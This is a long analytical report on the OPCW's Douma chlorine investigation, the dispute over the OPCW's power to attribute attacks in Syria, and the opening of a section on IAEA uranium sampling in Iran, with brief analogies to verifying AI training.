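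Henderson's third objection is harder to answer. The cylinder lay on a bed that was not under the hole, and it pointed in the opposite direction from the one in which it had apparently struck the roof. He could not find a sequence of events that would have taken it there. The IIT's ballistics expert proposed that it had dropped to the floor at low speed, turned over and bounced onto the bed. A wardrobe damaged only at the top and a broken shower unit were consistent with this. The expert showed that such a bounce was possible, but nobody reproduced it, and debris hid part of the floor where the cylinder would have left a mark.

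The IIT also tested whether someone could have thrown the cylinder from a neighbouring building. Specialists dropped replicas from 16 metres, and the OPCW report concludes that a cylinder landing flat from that height would not have broken through the roof. Computer models gave the same result and put the speed needed to break through at 50 to 60 metres per second. No taller building stood beside the rooftop site.

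To place the cylinders by hand, people would have had to carry two assemblies of almost 300 kilograms each up several flights of narrow stairs during heavy shelling. They would also have needed a suitable crater in each building. The cylinder on the terrace bore a grid pattern that matched a metal mesh lying beside it, which suggests it struck the mesh at speed. Russia's experts thought a 120-millimetre mortar or artillery shell had made the terrace crater, but the FFM looked for the fragment marks such an explosion leaves and found none. Russia also pointed to traces of the explosive TNT at the bedroom site, but the laboratories found TNT in 20 samples from across the town, which had been bombarded for weeks.

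The trajectory simulations are somewhat less decisive than their number suggests. The two cylinders were identical, but the one on the terrace seems to have landed nose-down and the one in the bedroom almost flat. In the model, a cylinder that leaves the aircraft at 101 degrees lands flat and one that leaves at 105 degrees lands on its nose, so a single helicopter could have caused both impacts. But nobody knows the actual release angles, and a model this sensitive to them can be made to fit very different landings. The strongest evidence for a drop from the air is the energy needed to cause the damage.

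The OPCW only partly answered Russia's objection about altitude. Russia had argued that a helicopter at 200 metres over an active combat zone would inevitably be shot down. The FFM replied that it had made no assumptions about aircraft. The IIT later consulted pilots and military analysts, and judged that a flight at up to 1,000 metres was feasible for these helicopters. It added that the attack took place after sunset, and that a missile system Jaysh al-Islam had once captured was out of use. These points make a low flight credible but don't fully explain why a crew would have risked ground fire at around 175 metres. In its first report, the IIT had suggested about 4,000 metres as a safer height in daylight.

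### How 43 people died

Russia reasonably asked how the gas could have caused the deaths at the rooftop site. The gas had escaped from the cylinder through an opening of about three centimetres, into a damaged and therefore well-ventilated room at the top of the building, but most of the dead lay on the first and second floors. In 2019 the FFM replied only that it had not tried to relate the number of deaths to the quantity of gas, because it didn't know enough about the building, the air flow or the number of people inside.

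Four years later the IIT gave a fuller answer using dispersion models, in which the gas sank quickly through the building and into its only staircase. People on the third floor almost certainly could not have escaped after about 20 seconds, nor could people on the second after a minute. The gas reached a lethal concentration on every floor within three minutes. Residents had been sheltering in the basement from conventional bombs. Some who noticed the gas climbed the stairs towards its source, because the usual advice after earlier chlorine attacks was to seek higher ground. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* quotes the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, as calling the basement and the upper floors "lethal places to stay".

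The IIT gave anonymous accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist who was new to the case. The toxicologist concluded that the accounts fitted a sudden, high dose of chlorine. The OPCW report acknowledges that none of the symptoms is exclusive to chlorine and that a diagnosis from symptoms alone may not be conclusive.

According to another version of the staging claim, the victims had died elsewhere and someone brought their bodies to the building. The IIT saw no wounds from blows or shrapnel in the verified images. Bodies that rescuers carried out in the early hours of 8 April were in full rigor mortis, and the IIT inferred that these people had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. That rules out bodies several days old. But 16 hours earlier was before the attack, so rigor mortis alone cannot show that the people died in it.

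Russia relied heavily on witnesses from the local hospital. On 26 April 2018 it brought people who had appeared in a widely circulated hospital video to the OPCW's headquarters and said the video was staged. Their testimony concerned the hospital, not the building 200 metres away where the 43 died. The IIT's toxicologist accepted that dust from the air strikes might explain some of the milder breathing trouble at the hospital. A witness could therefore have truthfully described patients who had not inhaled gas, but that would not cast doubt on the deaths in the other building.

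No pathologist examined the dead. The FFM considered exhuming bodies and told Syria so in April 2018. Syria replied on 4 May with a list of conditions, and the inspectors dropped the idea because of the time that had passed. An autopsy might have shown the damage that chlorine does to the lungs. The cause of death therefore remains a well-supported inference from the chemistry, images, witness accounts and models.

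### Whose helicopter it was

The cylinders' low horizontal speed at impact pointed to a helicopter and excluded an aeroplane. Of the seven airbases within range, only Dumayr showed activity between 19:00 and 20:00. Flight observers recorded five Mi-8/17 transport helicopters leaving Dumayr between 19:00 and 19:23, and five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. These times are consistent, since the 32-kilometre journey takes just under eight minutes at the helicopter's top speed of 250 kilometres an hour.

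The IIT had information that seven such helicopters at Dumayr were working for the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit under Brigadier-General Souheil al-Hassan. The frames around the cylinders had wheels, fins and lifting lugs. The IIT had earlier reported that Syrian helicopters dropped weapons with similar parts at Ltamenah and Saraqib.

Russia flew the same type of helicopter in Syria and had forces at Dumayr, so the OPCW report rules out Russian involvement less directly than it rules out bleach. The IIT had received no conclusive information that any air force other than Syria's was operating the helicopters seen over Douma, and nothing that implicated another state. It couldn't tell whether one helicopter or two had dropped the cylinders. Sources named a radio call sign, but the times did not match. At least two sources described Syrian officers discussing chlorine weapons that evening,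 but the IIT couldn't corroborate the account sufficiently and did not rely on it. It also couldn't establish who gave the order. The finding against the Syrian air force depends partly on that force's earlier conduct and on the lack of evidence against anyone else. This is enough to meet the "reasonable grounds" standard but would probably be open to dispute in a criminal court.

### Chain of custody and evidence from outside Syria

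Russia and Syria accused the FFM of breaking the chain of custody and relying on samples and witnesses from outside government territory. Some of the facts behind the complaint are correct. Russia counted 39 of the 129 samples as coming from unidentified people, and 11 of the 44 the laboratories analysed came from alleged witnesses. The OPCW replied that its records for those items begin when it receives them, and that it weighs them according to how many people have handled them.

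The objection is much weaker against the samples that the FFM collected itself. Inspectors took 81 samples in Douma, with Syrian representatives present. Syria had agreed to terms of reference that entitled it to a portion of each environmental sample, and the OPCW delivered the portions. Russia complained that the inspectors had divided the samples in the Netherlands and handed over Syria's share six months late. The OPCW answered, correctly, that the terms set no time or place, but dividing the samples in Douma would have prevented the suspicion. Syria still had material it could have used to challenge the results, and it gave the IIT no evidence for its version of events.

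A more technical complaint went largely unanswered. Russia noted that two laboratories had analysed the same 33 environmental samples, but their results for chlorinated products agreed in only one case. The inspectors replied that they regarded each laboratory's findings as factual, which does not explain the discrepancy. Different methods or detection limits could account for it. The IIT's chemist re-examined the underlying data, and a third laboratory and a forensic institute tested further samples, but the IIT didn't explain the original discrepancy either.

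The rooftop site had also changed before the inspectors arrived. Photographs show that someone had turned the cylinder and removed most of its frame. Jaysh al-Islam held the town until 8 April and pro-government forces held it afterwards, so each side could suspect the other. The IIT judged the changes immaterial to its conclusions. That judgment is reasonable for the chemical traces and the crater, which nobody could easily have moved, but less so for arguments that depend on the cylinder's exact position.

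The criticism of the interviews is stronger. The FFM questioned 26 of its 39 witnesses outside Syria, as its mandate allowed. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, a critical review of the FFM's methods, objects that the mission did not explain how it had found new witnesses in October 2018, six months after the first interviews, and that it merged all the testimony into one account without analysing the discrepancies. The OPCW refuses to identify witnesses, in order to protect them, and the IIT had reliable indications that medical staff and rescuers had faced threats. The IIT's 27 further interviews broadened the evidence, but outsiders still cannot compare one statement with another.

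Russia insisted that the inspectors must gather evidence themselves at the scene, a demand that Shulgin (2022) repeated in another *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* three months before the IIT reported. Syria had made that impossible. It refused the IIT access to the sites and did not answer a December 2021 request to meet at any place it chose. It had taken both cylinders away in 2018, saying that it needed them for its own investigation, and never shared the results. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that the cylinders were gone, reportedly because of an air strike the month before. The lack of fresh evidence from Douma limits what the IIT could prove, but Syria can hardly hold that against the team.

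### The dissenting inspectors and the edited report

The most damaging objection to the FFM came from Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the team who had helped draft its first report. In June 2018 he protested in an email, which WikiLeaks published in November 2019, that others had altered the text. He complained that the edited version singled out chlorine gas, although other substances, including bleach, could have left the same traces. He also objected that it described the levels as high, when most were in the range of parts per billion, and left out a discussion of how poorly the reported symptoms matched chlorine. According to leaked minutes, toxicologists whom team members consulted in June 2018 also doubted that the symptoms matched chlorine.

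The OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), a June draft that later became public, offered the mission's "findings and conclusions". In July, the OPCW published only an interim report, which Guterres (2018), the UN Secretary-General, passed to the Security Council. It stated that the laboratories had found various chlorinated organic chemicals and that work on their significance was continuing. Whelan's protest therefore seems to have had some effect at first. But the final report of March 2019 again identified chlorine as the likely agent, and it did not present his doubts or Henderson's analysis as dissenting views.

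The OPCW commissioned an inquiry into the leaks, and Arias announced the results in February 2020. The investigators found that the two men, whom they called Inspectors A and B, had breached their duty of confidentiality. Arias said Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and had written his assessment without authorisation and with incomplete information. Whelan had never visited the sites in Douma and had left the organisation in August 2018, before most of the analysis took place. Both men disputed this account of their roles in the Douma investigation.

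The inquiry concerned the breach of confidentiality and did not settle the scientific dispute, since an employee who broke the rules could still be right about the crater. Shulgin (2020), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*, asked the OPCW to invite both inspectors and the three outside engineers to discuss whether the cylinders had fallen or someone had placed them. Russia plainly had an interest in prolonging the controversy, but the proposal was sensible. A recorded technical meeting might have quickly shown that much of the argument depended on the choice of 500 metres.

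Henderson sent the IIT his assessment in 2019, and the OPCW report addresses his main arguments. The control sample, the conifer wood and the tetrachlorophenol deal with the suggestion that ordinary bleach or general contamination produced the traces. A compound that only chlorine gas can make is informative even in tiny amounts, so low levels alone are not an objection. But the IIT ranked the samples without publishing the concentrations, so an independent chemist cannot test its ranking or Whelan's complaint. It also did not explain why its toxicologist and the earlier ones reached different conclusions.

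Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, describes the IIT's report as another attempt to cover up what happened. The evidence does not support so strong a charge. The dissenters had a fair complaint about how the OPCW handled disagreement in 2018 and 2019, and the organisation would have done better to publish their objections together with a reply. But there is far less evidence that unknown people carried the two cylinders into the buildings, as the dissenters suggest, than that a helicopter dropped them.

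### Evidence that could have settled the rest

Several questions remained open because nobody carried out tests that were possible at the time. In most cases, Syria or Russia controlled the necessary evidence.

| Open question | Test that could have settled it | Who could have made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Do other laboratories find the same traces? | Analysis of the divided samples by laboratories that both sides had chosen, with all concentrations published | Syria and the OPCW |
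| Did chlorine kill the 43 people? | Autopsies soon after the attack | The authorities in control of Douma |
| Could a cylinder land as these two did? | Drops of replicas from about 140 to 250 metres onto copies of the roofs | The OPCW or any interested government |
| Did the cylinders fall at high speed? | Joint examination of the metal | Syria, until the cylinders were lost in 2021 |
| Which helicopter dropped them? | Flight logs and radar records | Syria and Russia |

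The OPCW's clearest missed opportunity was in the drop trials. The IIT used them to examine a 16-metre fall from a neighbouring building, and relied on computer models for the much longer fall that it considered likely. A full-scale trial, under conditions that Henderson and the IIT's experts had agreed on beforehand, would have tested the central claim directly.

The divided samples are the closest parallel to recomputing a training step, because both sides held part of the same material and could have repeated the analysis. But only the accused government and its ally had the flight records, and neither gave the IIT any official flight data. When the OPCW asked Russia in January 2022 for any information it had about the attack, Russia replied that it had no duty to cooperate because the decision behind the IIT was unlawful.

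## Whether the OPCW had the authority to name perpetrators

The Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which the UN and the OPCW ran together from 2015 to 2017, named perpetrators in Syria under a mandate that Russia had voted for. If Russia's real objection was to the IIT's mandate, it should have been more willing to accept the JIM's conclusions.

### The investigation that Russia approved

The Security Council created the JIM by a unanimous vote on 7 August 2015. According to the UN (2015), the JIM was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" whoever had carried out, organised or sponsored chemical attacks in Syria, including governments. The Council also repeated that it would respond to violations of its 2013 resolution on Syria's chemical weapons with measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force. Russia could have vetoed the resolution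 but voted for it, even though the investigation might name its ally, the Syrian government, and such measures could follow.

The JIM blamed both the Syrian government and Islamic State for chemical attacks, according to the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the decision by which members later gave the OPCW a similar task. The JIM held Syrian forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian government responsible for an attack with the nerve agent sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It attributed attacks at Marea and Um-Housh to Islamic State. The first reports against Syria appeared in August and October 2016, and Russia, Syria's ally, still backed a renewal of the JIM's mandate that November.

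The consent lasted one more year. On 24 October 2017, two days before the JIM reported on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed the next renewal. The UN reported that eleven members voted for it, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. An American draft failed by the same margin on 16 November, with China and Egypt abstaining (UN News, *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*). A competing draft from Bolivia also failed. On 17 November, Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension (UN News, *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons*, 2017), and the mandate expired.

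A week before the last two vetoes, Shulgin set out Russia's position to the OPCW's Executive Council. Russia had supported the JIM in 2015 and 2016, he said, because it expected independent and professional work. He did not dispute the JIM's authority to name a culprit. His objections concerned the evidence:

- the Syrian aircraft had passed five kilometres from Khan Shaykhun and could not have dropped a bomb where the crater was;
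- the crater looked like the result of an explosion on the ground, not of a falling 500-kilogram bomb;
- photographs showed children with dilated pupils, although sarin constricts them;
- the investigators had not visited the town, and had relied on witnesses from an area under the control of a jihadist group.

The missing visit did limit the investigation, but Shulgin concluded from it that the JIM should have told the Security Council that it could not establish the full picture. By that standard, nobody could attribute an attack in any place too dangerous for investigators to reach, which would have ruled out much of the Syrian war. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that Russia also wanted substantial reform of the process before agreeing to any further investigations.

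The JIM is therefore evidence that consenting to a mandate in advance does not guarantee that a state will accept the findings. The test is imperfect, because Syria had no vote in the Security Council and the consent came from its protector, Russia. Approving a body's purpose also does not mean agreeing to every method it will use, and Shulgin's complaints were mostly about methods. Two governments would have less room for such complaints if they agreed beforehand exactly how a referee would recompute a training step.

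Consent made some difference, because Russia argued about flight paths and craters, which other governments could examine for themselves, rather than about legality. But because the mandate needed renewal, Russia could end the investigation without persuading anyone that its findings were wrong. If a referee's mandate on AI training lapsed unless both governments renewed it, either government could end it in the same way after an unwelcome ruling.

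### The decision of June 2018

After the JIM ended, no international inspectorate was responsible for identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Eleven states, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, called a special session of the OPCW Conference for 26 and 27 June 2018. It met less than three months after the attack on Douma and less than four months after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England.

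Britain proposed a draft decision with the support of 30 other states. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and none of the five won more than 23 votes, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). Russia and China withdrew a rival draft in favour of one from Burundi. The British draft passed by 82 votes to 24, and Burundi then withdrew its own. McLeish counts 26 abstentions in *Chemical weapons*, a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

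The decision instructed the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria in cases where the FFM had found use or likely use and the JIM had not issued a report. The Secretariat had to report to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and share information with the UN body that prepares evidence for prosecutions over crimes in Syria. Outside Syria, it could help identify perpetrators only if a state investigating an attack on its own territory asked the Director-General for experts.

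The votes on the attribution power and its consequences ran as follows.

| Date | Body and proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Conference: create the attribution power | 82 | 24 | 26 | Adopted |
| October 2018 | Executive Council: 2019 budget, including money for attribution | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed |
| November 2018 | Conference: Russian and Chinese plan for a working group to review the new power | 30 | 82 | 31 | Failed |
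| November 2018 | Conference: 2019 budget | 99 | 27 | 18 | Adopted |
| November 2018 | Conference: computer systems to support the June decision | 94 | 26 | 23 | Adopted |
| April 2021 | Conference: suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Adopted |
| July 2026 | Executive Council: restore Syria's rights | – | – | – | Adopted by consensus |

The June 2018 decision passed because the Conference does not count abstentions. Supporters had 77% of the 106 votes cast for or against. If the 26 abstaining states had counted towards the total, the proposal would have needed 88 votes and failed by six. The 2021 suspension would have failed by four on the same basis. The June decision was valid under the voting rule, but fewer than half of the Convention's members voted for it.

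Opposition to the June decision extended beyond Syria and countries friendly to it. India, South Africa, the Philippines and Viet Nam voted against it, along with Russia, China, Iran and Syria. McLeish describes three groups at the review conference that November: supporters of the decision, opponents, and a quiet group that had no strong view or saw no way to reconcile the two sides.

### Whether the Convention allowed it

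Russia's delegation mainly argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is one of the most important parts of this power. The first claim is broadly right, but the second does not follow from it. Naming the air force that dropped a cylinder does not coerce anybody, and sanctions or military action would be a separate step. In the June decision, members acknowledged that the Security Council has "primary responsibility" for international peace and security, but this does not give it the sole right to establish facts. UN commissions of inquiry have named the parties responsible for war crimes without the Council's authorization. Russia's reading would also have allowed any permanent member to block a finding about itself or an ally, as Russia had just done by ending the JIM.

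Iran argued more narrowly that the Convention gave neither the Director-General nor the Secretariat a right to attribute responsibility. This objection is stronger, because no article of the treaty explicitly says that the staff may name a perpetrator. Supporters relied on the general powers of the Conference in Article VIII. Paragraph 19 allows it to take decisions on any matter within the scope of the Convention, and paragraph 20 requires it to oversee the treaty's implementation, act to promote its purpose and review compliance. The Convention forbids states to use chemical weapons, and members can hardly review compliance with that ban if they may not ask which state used them.

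An opponent could reply that reviewing compliance is the Conference's task, and that the Conference may not give the Secretariat a function the treaty does not mention. The June decision seems to have been written with this objection in mind. It cites a paragraph of the Convention's Verification Annex that requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report any information that might help to identify the origin of the weapons. It then describes the new task in similar words, as identifying perpetrators by reporting on all information potentially relevant to the weapons' origin. This ties attribution to an existing duty of inspectors, but it does not fully answer the objection, because chemists might trace a sample of sarin to a particular stockpile without learning who fired the shell.

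India, which unlike Russia had no ally to protect in Syria, made the most careful objection. In its *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, 2018), it said that it supported impartial investigation and wanted perpetrators held accountable. But it said the new powers amounted to an amendment of the Convention, which members could make only through the Article XV procedure. It also complained that the sponsors had not finished consulting, that the Director-General would gain "unprecedented and unchecked powers", and that the investigator would become the judge.

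Whether the June decision required an amendment matters partly because a single state can block one. Article XV requires a majority of all members with no state voting against, so Syria alone could have defeated an amendment. India was right that amendment was the proper route if the decision changed the treaty, but two-thirds of the votes were enough if it only applied powers the Conference already had.

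The IIT has answered the complaint that it acts as both investigator and judge by limiting what it claims. In its latest report, published in January 2026 (OPCW, 2026), it says that it is not a judicial body and has no authority to make final findings of non-compliance. This keeps to the OPCW's usual division between staff and member states, and it addresses much of India's concern. The division is less clear in practice, however. In June 2018 the Conference relied on the JIM's findings to declare that Syria's use of chemical weapons showed "by direct implication" that it had failed to declare and destroy them all. Once the staff had named Syria as the user, the members needed little further reasoning to reach their legal conclusion.

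The supporters have the stronger textual argument. The Convention gives the Conference wide powers and does not reserve attribution to the Security Council, and the staff already had a duty to report on the origin of weapons. But no court has ruled on this. The Conference or the Executive Council can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it, and neither has done so. The majority that wanted the power therefore also decided that it was lawful, and Russia could keep calling it illegal with no neutral ruling against that view. The same dispute could arise over AI training if a treaty did not say who decides whether a referee has stayed within its mandate.

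Russia's record suggests that legality was not its main concern. In 2017 it accepted the JIM's authority but rejected its findings. From 2018 it also rejected the OPCW's authority to name perpetrators. A better procedure could in principle have met India's objection, but it is hard to name one that would have satisfied Russia.

### Money, information and the loss of Syria's vote

After losing the vote, the opponents tried to block funding for the attribution power. When the Executive Council considered the 2019 budget in October 2018, 27 members voted for it, five voted against and eight abstained, leaving it one vote short of the 28 it needed. The budget then went to the full Conference, which had an easier voting rule. Russia and Iran forced votes on three amendments there and lost them all, and the budget passed by 99 votes to 27.

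Five days before that Council session, according to McLeish, the Dutch authorities told the OPCW's Director-General that they had disrupted a Russian operation against the organisation in April 2018. The Dutch defence minister said that Russian military intelligence officers had come close to the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for intercepting wireless traffic and were preparing to break into its networks. The Dutch had expelled them on 13 April, six days after the Douma attack. The Secretariat found no evidence that it had lost information.

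Shulgin told the Executive Council that Russia had also denied the IIT's members access to its confidential data (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Alexander V. Shulgin*, 2019). One reason was that the Secretariat had agreed to share material with the UN's evidence-gathering body without approval from the OPCW's governing organs. He complained that the Secretariat was building the IIT behind closed doors, that member states could only take note of its documents, and that most of the team came from countries hostile to the Syrian government.

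Some of this criticism of how the Secretariat had proceeded was fair. Members who had voted for the new power had an interest in a public debate about the team's terms of reference, and they had little to lose from one. The complaint about nationality is weaker now. According to the OPCW, staff from all five of its regional groups worked on the IIT's fifth report, and Russia rejected that report too.

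In its first report, published in April 2020, the IIT concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017 and chlorine on 25 March. Syria, which had repeatedly refused to cooperate, "categorically" denied this. Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Security Council that all of Syria's chemical weapons had been destroyed and that the report showed no trace of due diligence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia*. The second report, on Saraqib, followed on 12 April 2021.

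Later that month the Conference suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Executive Council, stand for election to the Council or hold any office in the organisation. No member had received this penalty before. The Oman Observer reported that, under the motion, Syria would regain these rights once member states decided it had fully declared its chemical weapons and the facilities that made them.

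The number of states voting against had fallen from 24 to 15 since 2018. The two votes were on different questions, and some opponents may have moved to abstaining, so the fall does not prove that the IIT's reports had changed minds. But two rounds of attribution had not eroded support for the OPCW's new role, although Russia had warned that they would. Reuters judged the penalty largely symbolic. It did not open any site to inspection, produce any documents or stop Syria from refusing to meet the IIT over Douma.

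### What changed after Assad fell

Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. His fall put the accused government's archives, sites and officials under the control of people with no reason to protect it, which rarely happens in a dispute over an international finding.

The IIT was then nine months into an investigation of an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The new authorities gave the team full access to the country and handed over documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with any IIT investigation. In January 2026 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped at least one yellow cylinder of chlorine on a cave system near a hospital. The gas injured 35 people the team identified by name and affected dozens more. The helicopter was operating under the Tiger Forces, which the IIT had also linked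 to the Douma attack.

The physical evidence was better than at Douma in one respect, because the OPCW had held the Kafr Zeita cylinder since April 2017. The IIT's specialists could measure it, examine its internal corrosion, look for traces of reactive chlorine in its paint and test how much zinc its brass valve had lost, and they used the results to assess the possibility of staging. But the cylinder reached the OPCW more than six months after the attack, so the team had to rely on other people's account of where it had been.

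The IIT also reconsidered the Assad government's explanations and found no concrete information to support any of them. This is some evidence against them, since the team now had access that the old government had denied it. But it is not decisive, because officials may have destroyed files before they fled, and the new government had more reason to look for evidence against its predecessor than for evidence that would clear it.

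Assad's government never accepted the finding and denied the attacks for as long as it existed. The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, is a former insurgent who led the offensive that overthrew Assad. His government's cooperation shows that a state can reverse its position completely when its rulers change, but the case gives no evidence that a government will accept an adverse finding in time.

### What the hidden weapons confirm

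When Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The organisation now has reason to believe there were more than 100 others. Adedeji Ebo, the UN's deputy disarmament chief, told the Security Council that OPCW inspectors had visited over 20 places between March 2025 and March 2026, taken 19 samples and collected more than 6,000 documents (Rev transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). At least two of the places seemed to be sites that Syria should have declared.

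In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets from Assad's time had been found, according to *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Naharnet. By July the Executive Council had approved plans to destroy part of the newly declared stock, including materials for making a nerve agent, at a site north of Damascus. A Syrian official told Reuters that some of the munitions resembled those used in deadly gas attacks during the war.

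These discoveries give physical support to one charge, that Syria's declarations were false. Members had inferred this in 2018, reasoning that Syria could not have dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 unless it had kept some of its stock in 2013 and 2014 or made more since. The discoveries also contradict Russia's 2020 statement to the Security Council that Syria's whole arsenal had been destroyed.

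The reverse inference is weaker, because a government can hide old bombs without having used them on a particular town. Hidden sarin munitions make the attributions of the sarin attacks at Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah somewhat more believable, since they show that Syria could still have had the means. They add less support to the attribution at Douma, where the weapon was chlorine, an ordinary commercial chemical that Syria could have obtained without a secret stockpile. The physical evidence that a helicopter dropped the two cylinders there does not depend on the discovery of the bombs and rockets.

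The weapons do affect Syria's credibility. The government that denied the Douma attack had also told the OPCW that its declaration was complete, which was untrue. That is a good reason to give the denial less weight, but it is not evidence about who was flying over Douma on 7 April 2018. Flight logs, orders for modified cylinders or aircrew testimony would be, and the new government is better placed than anyone to look for them.

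Evidence can be lost even when a government is willing to cooperate. In January 2026 inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine storage containers and 75 undeclared cylinders. They found the containers, but the cylinders were gone. The Syrian authorities traced the cylinders to a scrapyard, where they had reportedly been destroyed, and inspectors saw only fragments that might have come from them. Ebo did not describe the cylinders' design or contents, so they may have had nothing to do with chlorine attacks, but nobody can now compare them with the cylinders from Douma. Several members of the Security Council asked Syria to explain the loss.

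Russia also argues that material found in Syria now has no reliable history, because armed groups held much of the country at various times and air strikes wrecked many of the sites. That is a sensible warning about any single object, but as a general explanation for the hidden weapons it conflicts with the Assad government's own account. Lennie Phillips, who led the FFM from 2015 to 2017, told the Security Council that Assad's chemical weapons officials had always insisted they never lost control of their weapons. They moved equipment and chemicals out of threatened sites before opposition forces arrived.

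### The return of Syria's rights

On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights and privileges. Qatar, which had represented Syria at the OPCW for a time after Assad's fall, submitted the draft decision. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, sixty-six other states co-sponsored it and the Council adopted it by consensus. In *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits the result to consultations that Qatar had led.

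The Council justified the decision by citing "a significant change in circumstances" since the fall of Assad. It acted before Syria's declaration was complete. In March, Greece had counted 19 unresolved issues in Syria's original declaration, and inspectors had yet to visit most of the suspected sites, partly because war in the region had put further visits on hold. The Council said it would keep monitoring Syria's progress. Member states were rewarding a government for letting inspectors in, which is a sensible incentive, but their vote does not show that Syria has declared everything. The vote also did not reassess the IIT's findings, since a state could welcome the new government's cooperation and still think the IIT unlawful.

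Russia had taken that position a year earlier. In his June 2025 *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*, Nebenzia welcomed the working relationship between the OPCW and Damascus but said Russia's objections still stood. He still considered the IIT illegitimate and the Douma report a forgery, and he based the forgery charge on the leaked drafts and the dissenting inspectors.

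Russia's position had not changed by March 2026. In a speech to the Security Council, its representative praised the transitional government's constructive approach but called the IIT an "illegitimate and biased body". He said the Kafr Zeita report resembled a second-rate action film. In his retelling, the gas entered the ventilation shafts and killed civilians, whereas the IIT's summary describes gas spreading through a valley and mentions injuries but no deaths. His complaint about the chain of custody had more substance, because six months of the cylinder's custody are unaccounted for.

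He also objected that nobody from the FFM or the IIT had gone to Kafr Zeita, although the new authorities would have let them. Russia had made the same complaint about Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and had demanded on-site work throughout the Douma investigation. Yet when Syria finally opened its sites, Nebenzia called attempts to begin new inspections unjustified and urged the OPCW to concentrate on the material it already had. His reason was that years of fighting had spoiled the sites, but the two demands leave investigators little they could do to satisfy Russia, which can fault them whether or not they visit a site.

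## Iran's objections to the IAEA's findings on undeclared uranium

Unlike the OPCW's investigators in Syria, who examined attacks with a known place and date, the IAEA's inspectors in Iran had to judge whether the country had once handled undeclared uranium at places it had since cleared or demolished. Some of the information that led them there came from Iran's enemies, above all Israel. Iran had accepted IAEA inspections in a 1974 safeguards agreement, so it could not object that the inspectors had no mandate, as Russia had objected to the IIT. It disputes the inspectors' conclusions and what the Board of Governors did with them.

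### What a speck of uranium can show

Every process that handles nuclear material releases traces of it, however well sealed the equipment, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis*, a guide from one of the European laboratories that test samples for the IAEA. Inspectors collect these traces by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths ten centimetres square, a method called environmental sampling. The IAEA says the method began in Iraq in the 1990s, where bombing had destroyed a nuclear facility and inspectors could not take samples in the usual way.

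The agency's laboratory in Austria screens each cloth, gives it a code and sends it to outside laboratories from most regions of the world, according to the trade magazine Spectroscopy (2025). Those laboratories can measure the whole cloth, which gives an average, or search it for single particles. In a particle search, a machine finds uranium among millions of specks of dust and measures its isotopes, the forms of uranium that differ in mass. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Particle analysis can also indicate whether the material has been in a reactor, what process produced it and how old it is, the IAEA says.

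Unenriched uranium can still be man-made. The IAEA calls particles "anthropogenic" if they come from chemical processing, according to a report on samples from Syria by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. Such traces can last for years. Israel bombed an undeclared Syrian reactor in 2007, and the samples, taken at a related site in 2024, still contained processed uranium, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*.

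Inspectors can learn much less from particles about the quantity of uranium and its history. One gram of uranium oxide could supply about 170 billion spherical particles one micrometre across. A few particles on a cloth might come from a working plant or a contaminated container that once stood in the yard, or someone might have planted them. Dating a particle can show when the uranium was last purified, but not when the particle reached the site. To establish what happened there, inspectors also need documents, satellite images, purchase records or the equipment itself.

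### From the 2011 annex to the Israeli archive

The IAEA's Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after inspectors had established that Iran had experimented with undeclared nuclear material for years. That year the agency also learned that one member state held over a thousand pages of documents describing Iranian work on uranium salts, high explosives and a missile warhead. In a 117-page reply in 2008, Iran called the documents forged but confirmed some of the people, places and organisations named in them.

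The IAEA (2011) set out its case in an annex to its regular November report. By then it had received information from more than ten member states, including financial and travel records, and had questioned the original source about its forensic work on the documents. It judged the information "overall, credible". The information indicated that Iran had carried out activities relevant to a nuclear explosive under a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some of them might be continuing.

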